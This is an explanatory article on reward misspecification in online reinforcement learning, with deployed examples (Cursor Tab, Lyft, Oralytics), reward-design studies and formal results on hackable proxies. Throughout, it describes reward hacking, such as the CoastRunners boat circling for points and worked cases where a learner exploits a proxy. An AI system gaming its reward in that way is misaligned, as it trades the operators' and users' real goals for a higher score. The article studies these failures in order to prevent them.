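# Reward misspecification in online reinforcement learning: how deployed systems exploit runtime feedback, and whether explanations reveal it

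## How a deployed system learns from runtime feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. Most such programs learn in a simulator or from recorded data, and their developers stop the learning before release. In online reinforcement learning, the program keeps learning while people use it, so its trials affect real users. A popular code editor and at least one large ride-hailing service have used this method. Developers have to write a formula that turns response times, clicks or accepted suggestions into a score, but a system can learn to raise that score without giving its operator or its users what they wanted.

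### The learning loop

*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) uses the example of a web application that can rent extra servers when traffic grows. Its experiments use SWIM, a simulated application of this kind. The application's *state* at any moment includes its request rate, response time and number of running servers. The learner picks an *action*, such as adding a server or changing nothing. The rule that leads from state to action is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. After the action, the state changes and the learner receives a *reward*, a single number computed from the monitoring software's measurements. The reward rises with user satisfaction and falls with infrastructure costs.

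One reward rates one step, which is too short a view. A new server costs money at once and pays off only if the traffic lasts. The learner therefore aims at the cumulative reward,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody knows the future rewards, so many algorithms keep an estimate of them. The *value function* $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest $Q$, and when the next reward arrives it corrects the estimate, upwards if things went better than predicted. A close relative, $V(s)$, estimates how good it is to be in state $s$ at all.

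Before software engineers added learning to self-adaptive systems, which are programs that reconfigure themselves while running, they had a standard model of how these systems work. It is a cycle of four activities that share a knowledge base: monitor the system, analyse the data, plan a change and execute it. Traditionally, engineers fill the knowledge base with rules, such as a response time above which the system adds a server. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe how learning fits into this cycle. Monitoring supplies the state, and a learned policy replaces the knowledge base. Choosing an action from the policy replaces both analysis and planning, since it settles whether to change anything and what to change. After execution, the system uses the reward and the new state to update the policy,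 a step the old cycle lacked. Nobody can read the weights of the policy's neural network the way an engineer could read the old rules, and the reward function is the main part of the decision logic that people still write by hand.

### Objective, formula and log

It helps to distinguish between what the operator wants, what the reward formula computes, and what the logs record. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) separates the first two. Its "ideal specification" is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, and its "design specification" is the simplified stand-in that the designer builds into the system. It also defines a "revealed specification", which is what the system then does. For a system that learns in use, the log should be considered separately because the formula can only use what the log contains.

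Code completion, where an editor proposes the next few lines and the programmer accepts or ignores them, shows both gaps. The first is between the objective and the formula. The operator wants people to write good software with less effort, but no instrument measures that, so the formula might count accepted suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* recounts that the company tuned its original Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise as well for accepted characters that stay in the code. The second gap is between the formula and the log. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source rebuild of a completion tool that learns from its users. The editor logs a rejection whenever the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so someone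 who spends eleven seconds reading a long, correct suggestion is recorded as having rejected it.

Reward misspecification covers both cases because it is any gap between the reward the learner receives and the true objective, which is what the operator wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for the true objective that serves as the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting a misspecification to raise the reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for the same behaviour and attribute it to how people specified the task, not to a defect in the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm can make the behaviour worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

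A gap between the proxy and the true reward does not always lead to hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. A proxy can leave things out and still be unhackable, provided it never scores the worse of two available policies higher.

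### Why operators let a system learn in use

The older argument for online learning is that developers cannot know enough in advance, a problem the self-adaptive systems literature calls design-time uncertainty. To write adaptation rules by hand, they would have to foresee every state the system may meet and know the precise effect of every action. Feit and colleagues give the example of an application that picks its component services while running, so nobody knows the quality of those services beforehand. Developers may also know that switching on more features slows a system down without knowing by how much. In *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019) describe a remedy in which the system learns at runtime by trying adaptations it has never executed. Trying adaptations at random is slow, but using a structured map of the available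 options sped up learning by 7.2% on average across their four test systems.

With online learning, developers no longer have to predict what adding a server will do, but they must still write a formula that weighs a faster page against a larger bill. Feit and colleagues count this as a source of human error that online learning does not remove.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, that most reinforcement learning systems follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain when performance has dropped too far. Freezing is fine for a checkers program that has provably solved the game, but it hurts performance when the world is too complex for the learner to master beforehand and a reward signal keeps arriving after release. They call this situation "measurable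 deployment" and argue that the best learner in it never stops learning.

A deployed system faces four sources of change. Its own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content shifts what its users like. The environment also changes for outside reasons, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulation. The system's goals change as the operator's priorities change. Finally, the system encounters situations that its finite training phase did not include.

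Their own small experiment simulated a pendulum that has to stay upright while its joint gradually rusts. Copies of the policy frozen at intervals of 30,000 steps lost performance as the friction grew, while the version that kept learning stayed near the optimum, and the pattern held over 30 runs. The reward formula remained correct throughout, because the score still measured how upright and steady the pendulum was. Online learning is well suited to changes like this. It does much less for evolving goals, since a learner keeps maximising the old formula until somebody rewrites it. If the system changes its own users, the reward may even rise because the users have changed rather than because the service has improved.

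### Two systems in production

Behdin and colleagues offer two commercial examples. Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, which comes to over 400 million requests a day. The reward signal is whether the user accepts the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate it with a simplified formula: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

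$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so a model that maximises reward speaks up only when it puts that chance above 25%. The production formula is more complicated and also takes in the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model varies its output at random, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. The method requires on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the policy being updated. Cursor must therefore release each new version to users and collect their reactions before the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

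If the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in acceptance rate are both relative changes, then for the same amount of programming, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This helps anyone who is distracted by bad suggestions. But the formula rewards something very close to the acceptance rate, so the result shows that the learner did well by the formula, but not whether the accepted code was any better.

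Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, used online reinforcement learning to decide which driver should collect which rider. In the account by Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, the state is a driver's place and time together with local supply and demand, the action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the driver's dollar earnings from the trip, or zero for idling. The value function estimates what an available driver can expect to earn over the following hours. Suppose two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am and one goes on to make $300, the other $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is then $225. Leaving cancellations aside, a trip is worth

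$$r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s),$$

the fare $r$ plus the change in the driver's prospects between the starting point $s$ and the destination $s'$, discounted for the trip's duration $d$. A fare into a busy district thus beats an equal fare to a quiet suburb. Every few seconds the system chooses the set of pairings with the highest total worth, and the outcomes correct the value estimates straight away.

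An ordinary A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions, would have misled Lyft. Both groups draw on the same drivers, so better-placed cars would have helped the comparison group as well. The company instead switched the learner on and off for whole markets in alternating blocks of hours over a month. With it on, requests that found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft put the added revenue at more than $30 million a year and rolled the system out everywhere in 2021. (Its engineers call it the first documented matcher of its kind to learn in real time; *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim for a dispatcher in a major international market.)

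This is better evidence than Cursor's because cancellations and ratings were not in the reward. They could have worsened while driver earnings rose, but they did not. Azagirre and colleagues report that an early version did not account for some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a good number of cases.

Behdin and colleagues say little about faulty rewards. They limit their case for never-ending learning to settings where the signal "exists and can be trusted", and they concede that rewards may be sparse or delayed and that a failing sensor can corrupt learning. But they list click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates as reliable feedback, and GitHub's experience with acceptance rates is a direct counterexample. Their examples therefore do not clearly meet their own condition. They refer to reward hacking only by citing Skalse and colleagues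 in a list of works on safe reinforcement learning. A trustworthy signal matters more for a system that keeps learning than for a frozen one, because each update gives the policy another chance to move towards exploiting a fault in the reward formula.

### Live learning and laboratory benchmarks

A live system cannot be restarted repeatedly from the same state, as a simulator can. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that live systems have no separate environments for training and evaluation, and that often only one copy of the system exists. Lyft could not rerun a Friday night with a different matcher, so it needed the alternating blocks. Reinstalling last week's policy also does not undo the effects of this week's policy on users' habits.

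An experimenter who designs a game can write down both the proxy and the real goal and see where they diverge. In practical settings the true reward is not directly accessible, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that product owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that they train on one metric and then discover others they needed to protect. Users can partly make up for the missing score, but only if they notice the cheating. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) argue that people trying to get work done will expose a cheat that a simulator would record as a higher score. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a deployed system, unlike a program in a sealed simulator, can alter its own task specification, because part of that specification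 is its users' preferences.

Finally, every learner has to try actions that it does not yet rate as best. In a simulator, this uses computing time. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that a learner on a live system must perform reasonably well and act safely throughout, so operators restrict its experiments, and the logs then cover only a narrow range of situations. Some experimenting still happens. Cursor's model learns from random variation that appears in people's editors while they work, and a bad suggestion has already interrupted someone by the time the model receives the negative reward.

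## How reward functions are written, and where designers go wrong

A reward function for a live system usually starts as a list of what the operator cares about. The designer picks a measurement for each item, weights the measurements and adds them up. The reward for SWIM, the simulated web application from the previous section, has this form and is short enough to work through in full.

### A complete example: the SWIM reward

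SWIM runs on recorded real-world traffic. Besides adding or removing servers, its learner can adjust a *dimmer*, the proportion of requests that receive optional content such as recommendations, which brings in more money but takes more computing. Feit and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = 4R_{\text{satisfaction}} + 2R_{\text{revenue}} + R_{\text{cost}}.$$

Satisfaction depends on the average latency $x$, the delay before the application responds, apparently in seconds:

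$$R_{\text{satisfaction}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } x \le 0.02 \\ 0.5 - \dfrac{x-0.02}{0.98} & \text{if } 0.02 < x < 1 \\ -0.5 - \dfrac{x-1}{20} & \text{if } x \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

The curve starts at 0.5 for a near-instant response, drops to −0.5 at one second and then declines slowly. The other two terms are

$$R_{\text{revenue}} = \tau\lambda\,\bigl(d\,R_O + (1-d)\,R_M\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{cost}} = -\tau c s.$$

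Here $\tau$ is the length of a time step, $\lambda$ is the rate at which requests arrive and $d$ is the dimmer setting. A request earns $R_O$ with optional content and $R_M$ without it. Each of the $s$ servers costs $c$. Any action that changes the system carries a penalty of 0.1 on each of the three terms.

Feit and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. They mainly wanted to keep any one term from dominating the other two; a lesser aim was to stay close to the utility function that comes with SWIM. Balancing the terms suited their research on explaining how a learner trades one goal against another. A business would instead want weights that match what it gains and loses.

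The weights 4, 2 and 1 also do not fully determine how much each term counts. For latencies up to ten seconds, the satisfaction term stays between −0.95 and 0.5, while the revenue term grows in proportion to traffic, so satisfaction counts for relatively less at the busiest time of day.

The satisfaction curve can also surprise designers, because speeding up a nearly unusable site earns about as much reward as speeding up a fast one. Cutting the latency from 10 seconds to 2 raises the term from −0.95 to −0.55, a gain of 0.40, and cutting it from 0.42 seconds to 0.02 gains 0.41. This may be what an operator wants, since people who face a ten-second wait may have left already. An operator who regards ten-second pages as an emergency would need a different curve.

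Revenue depends on the requests that arrive, whether or not the application answers them in time. The revenue term does not include the number of servers, so within a single step the learner can change revenue only through the dimmer. During an overload, optional content earns the most because $\lambda$ is high, while each further second of delay lowers the reward by only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per step. If optional content earns enough, the formula gives a higher reward for showing it to everyone, even when that makes pages load very slowly.

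These failures are inferred from the formula, and Feit and colleagues do not report one. In the episode they describe in detail, the learner did the opposite by turning the dimmer down to zero when traffic rose, and satisfaction recovered.

### Three kinds of error

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the gaps between a reward and its goal into three kinds and uses them to build nine faulty rewards for testing learners. It explains the three kinds with examples from road traffic, and the SWIM formula can also illustrate each one.

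The first is *misweighting*, in which the reward includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. Suppose a city wants a traffic controller to shorten commutes and to reduce carbon emissions by limiting acceleration. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, the controller will cause more emissions than the city wanted. SWIM's satisfaction curve would be misweighted for the operator who wants slow pages fixed first.

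An *ontological* misspecification uses the wrong stand-in for a goal. A city could define congestion as a long average commute or as a low average speed. The two usually move together, but a learner that improves one may worsen the other. SWIM's revenue term has this weakness if the operator earns money only from requests that the application answers. Pan and colleagues also use this label for a reward that omits a goal, such as a reward for pandemic policy that ignores political cost.

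An error of *scope* is measuring the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. An operator who borrowed SWIM's formula and measured latency only at the servers would make a similar mistake, because heavy optional content also takes time to load on a phone.

Whether a formula has any of these errors depends on the true objective, so the same formula can be right for one operator and wrong for another. Fixing misweighting may only require changing a number, but a poor stand-in needs a different measurement, and a narrow scope needs measurements from places or periods that nobody was recording.

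### Reward shaping

Unlike the other terms, SWIM's penalty for changes is partly a hint about how to behave. Feit and colleagues give two reasons for it: changes use computing power, which is a real expense for the operator, and the penalty guides the learner towards a less jerky policy. Adding such guidance to a reward is called *reward shaping*.

Designers add hints because a faithful reward can be hard to learn from. If a learner receives 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise, it receives only zeros until it arrives by chance. Metzger and colleagues also cite findings that a reward modelled too closely on reality may slow learning. But a simpler, more generous reward may lead the learner to learn the wrong behaviour.

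Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They gave the learner a bonus for getting closer but no matching penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If the bonus were one point per metre and each lap took the bicycle 20 metres closer and then 20 metres away, every lap would earn 20 points. The bicycle could keep earning points without reaching the goal.

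Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one form of hint is safe. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a score for how promising each state is. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The reason becomes clear from adding up the discounted bonuses over a long run:

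$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can change the starting state. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For this to hold in a task that ends, the designer has to give the end states a potential of zero. Ignoring discounting, a bicycle with this bonus would lose 20 points riding away from the goal for every 20 it gained riding toward it.

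Under the theorem, a safe hint preserves the reward's existing goal, even if that goal is faulty. Adding one to SWIM would therefore not stop the learner earning revenue from unanswered requests.

SWIM's own penalty also lacks the safe form. Adding a server and then removing it returns the application to its starting state, so potential-based bonuses for the two changes would cancel, again ignoring discounting. SWIM's two penalties add up instead, so they can change which policy is best. This is appropriate to the extent that changes really burden the operator, but a distortion to the extent that the penalty only makes the behaviour look smoother. If the weights also apply to the penalty, a change lowers the reward by 0.7 in total, as much as 3.5 extra seconds of latency for one step on a slow site. The learner would still make a change whose benefits last for many steps.

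### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Specialists often use shaping and seldom check whether it is safe. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. At least 13 included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

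Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in depth, often by writing to the researchers. Eight of the ten used shaping, but only two of those acknowledged it. None of the eight described which parts of the reward were hints and which were the goal, or discussed whether the hints were safe.

Knox and colleagues propose a check that needs no training run. The designer picks two outcomes that any sensible person would rank the same way and calculates which one earns more reward. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those the crash earned more, presumably because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

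A further check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. If the chance of success is $p$, driving beats parking when

$$100p - 50(1-p) > 0,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one third. At that threshold, the car completes one trip for every two that end in a crash, or one crash per 10 kilometres driven. When Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards, none required safer driving than they estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

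One defence of lenient crash penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or openly treat the lenient penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to leaving the lenient penalty in place as part of the definition of good driving.

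Comparing outcomes in this way works only where people agree on the ranking. In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of everyone it affects. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) partly addresses this gap with a metric for how closely a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour match those the reward function implies. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

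### Designing by trial and error

The driving researchers mostly designed their reward functions by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written the reward as a weighted sum, trained a learner, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that designers had removed any such loopholes this way. But with this process, designers can find only the faults that appear in the conditions they test.

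Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour each to design a reward the same way, and watched them work.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Participants wrote a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

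The score itself, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, would have worked well as a reward, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% wrote a reward that failed to encode the task. A reward failed if, in at least one arrangement of food and water, its best policy did not score as well as the best policy under the true reward. Many of the mistakes did not show in the easier arrangements. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners.

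One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (a reward of 1), worst to be both (−1), and fairly good to be hungry but not thirsty (0.3). These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but they make standing by the water and drinking forever the best policy. The agent collects 0.3 at almost every step by doing so, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. As in the bicycle example, the agent can earn more by repeating a small reward than by finishing the task.

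Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to this habit of grading situations one at a time. They found it in 83% of participants, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The learner maximises the total reward, so a designer has to consider how much a policy would accumulate by staying in a moderately good situation indefinitely.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had *overfitted* their rewards, meaning they had tuned the rewards too closely to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less reliable than the 53%. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried earlier clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms, and Booth and colleagues ran those algorithms with their own settings instead of the participant's.

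Their computer experiments are stronger evidence for the same point. They trained learners on 5,196 different rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by the true score. Changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A reward that worked in a simulator therefore needs new tests if the operator changes the algorithm or its settings for live use.

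The participants were mostly students with an hour to spend, and a professional team with several months might do better. But unlike designers of live systems, the participants knew the true objective exactly, had only four numbers to choose, and could make mistakes without harming anyone.

### A reward designed for a live trial

Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, was designed more deliberately. Twice a day for 70 days, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a message before brushing time, and an electric toothbrush recorded the brushing that followed. Because this was a registered clinical trial, the researchers had to fix the algorithm, including its reward function, before participants began using the app.

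Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, first defined what they wanted to improve. Brushing quality is

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180),$$

where $B$ is the brushing time in seconds and $P$ is the time spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 keeps the learner from gaining by making people over-brush. The team also considered scoring how evenly people brushed the different parts of the mouth, but the sensors had captured this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study, so they left it out. Brushing quality is still a stand-in for healthy teeth, but the team chose it with the sensors' limits in mind.

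The learner is a *bandit* algorithm, which considers only the immediate reward of each action. The team preferred it to a full reinforcement learner because each participant supplies little data and the system has to run reliably without supervision. Without a correction, however, a bandit would favor any message that improves tonight's brushing, even if frequent messages annoy people until they ignore them all. The team therefore rewarded the learner with $R = Q - C$, where $C$ is a penalty for burdening the user.

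The penalty applies only when the learner sends a message. It is 100 if the participant has recently brushed well (average quality above 111) and has received messages on more than about half of recent occasions. Another 100 is added if the participant has received messages on more than about 80% of recent occasions, however well they brush. A participant who brushes well and has received messages 60% of the time should therefore get another one only if it would add more than 100 seconds of brushing on average.

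Trella and colleagues explain the cost as a crude estimate of what a message does to the future. In terms of the value function from the previous section, it stands in for

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid \text{no message}] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid \text{message}],$$

the expected loss in later brushing from sending a message now. It does not have the safe form of Ng, Harada and Russell, so no theorem guarantees that it leaves the best policy alone. The team does, however, follow the advice of Knox and colleagues to keep the goal and the training aid apart. The learner maximised $R$, and the researchers judged it by $Q$.

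They tested different penalty sizes on 72 simulated participants, with three strengths of message fatigue and 100 repetitions of each setting. A learner with no cost term did worst every time, for the average participant and for those who brushed least. Stronger fatigue generally required higher penalties, and the value of 100 for both penalties was a compromise.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had to assume how people would respond to messages. They built the simulator from recordings of 13 people who had never received any messages, and the simulated participants tired of messages at exactly the thresholds written into the cost term. The tests show that the penalty helps if the team's beliefs about fatigue are right, but not whether they are right.

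In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm had learned when messages help. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, 72 of whom supplied usable data. The algorithm had learned that a message was effective in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a message was ineffective in the morning for people who were already brushing for about 100 seconds and had opened the app. To check whether these findings were due to chance, the researchers reran the algorithm 500 times in simulations where messages made no difference in the situation being tested. Both findings stood out clearly from the reruns. A third, about poor brushers in the morning, did not and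 was probably due to chance.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that staff also checked whether the learner was assigning an unreasonable number of messages and never found a case. The cost term may have helped prevent this, but the system also kept the probability of sending a message within fixed limits. Because all participants had the same algorithm, the trial cannot separate their effects.

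## When raising a proxy reward lowers the true objective

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers trained a learner to maximise the score, which they assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the learner scored on average 20% more than human players.

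Krakovna and colleagues included the boat in their 2020 collection of such cases. They treat the targets as a shaping reward that lacks the safe, potential-based form, so the points changed which policy was best, much as the bonus for getting closer did for the simulated bicycle. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that most cases in the collection involve a reward that is too optimistic about some behaviour. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, or fail to foresee which actions will earn the most.

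Collected cases prove that raising a proxy reward can lower the true objective, but they give an operator little idea of when to expect this. An example small enough to calculate by hand is a useful first step toward predicting it.

### A proxy that looks good in the logs

Suppose a system can behave in three ways, and the operator has logs from an old policy that chose among them at random.

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy reward | How often the old policy chose it |
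|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 49.9% |
| C | −5 | 3 | 0.1% |

The proxy exactly matches the true value for A and B, which make up 99.9% of the logs. The correlation between proxy and true value across the logs is about 0.88, which most analysts would accept. But a learner that maximises the proxy will eventually always choose C. The average proxy reward then doubles from 1.5 to 3, while the average true value falls from 1.49 to −5.

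The correlation was high because it weights each behaviour by how often the old policy chose it, and the old policy hardly ever chose C. The learner changes those frequencies. Once it has stopped choosing A, only B and C remain, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation in logs from that stage would be −1.

Weaker optimisation gives a different result. In *best-of-n*, the system samples $n$ behaviours from the old policy and carries out the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

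| $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | −2.43 |

Up to $n = 7$, the system mostly replaces A with B, and both columns rise. Beyond that, there is little A left to replace, so further gains in the proxy have to come from C. An operator who checked the true value early on would find that the proxy was working well.

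### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no imperfect proxy remains safe however hard the learner optimises it. If the learner may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable under the definition given earlier only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives every policy the same score and is therefore useless.

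A proxy that is unhackable among pure behaviours can become hackable when policies mix them. Suppose a cautious proxy scores A and B at 1 and C at 0. Among the three pure behaviours it is unhackable, because it never scores a worse one above a better one. But a policy that chooses B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time has a true value of 1.93 and a proxy score of 0.99, while always choosing A has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. Switching from the mixture to A therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. More generally, each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of policies. Unless the directions for the proxy and the true reward coincide, some small change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

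Skalse and colleagues looked for restrictions that would avoid this result. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help. Limiting the learner to a finite list of policies works, because there is then always a useful imperfect proxy that is unhackable. This does little for most live systems, because a neural network can shift its probabilities by any small amount, and learners such as Cursor's vary their output at random in order to learn.

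A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, however, because the theorem establishes only that some harmful change of policy exists, and a learner may never come across it. The definition also counts pairs of policies that nobody needs to worry about, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. They still advise developers to treat a learned reward as a way of producing a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deploying it. This advice doesn't suit an online learner well, because its policy keeps changing after validation.

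### Staying close to the old policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that allows for imperfect but useful proxies. It argues that designers usually choose a measure that goes along with success under some familiar behaviour. A reward function therefore counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions of a *base policy*, such as the existing system or typical human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the example, always choosing C is reward hacking because −5 is below 1.49, but a policy that earned a mediocre 1.6 would not count.

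Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward:

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are relative to the base policy, $r$ is the correlation under that policy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under it. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of each action's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. Always choosing B gives $1/0.499 - 1$, or about 1. Always choosing C gives $1/0.001 - 1 = 999$. For B, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32 (the actual gain is 0.51). For C, the lower bound is far below zero, so the formula does not guarantee a gain.

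The remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away and maximise

$$\text{proxy reward} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.23. With that value, always choosing B scores 1.77, the old policy scores 1.50, and always choosing C scores −4.39. The best mixture under this formula chooses B about 99.4% of the time and C about 0.6%, for an average true value of 1.96. The learner therefore picks C six times as often as before, but the penalty keeps it from picking C even more often.

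Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio instead of the ratio itself. C is only ten times as far from the old policy as B by KL divergence, but about a thousand times as far by $\chi^2$. With a KL penalty of any strength, the average true value in the example never exceeds 1.79.

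The usual penalty also compares only the actions two policies choose, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations the policies lead to as well. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy, but over time it moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

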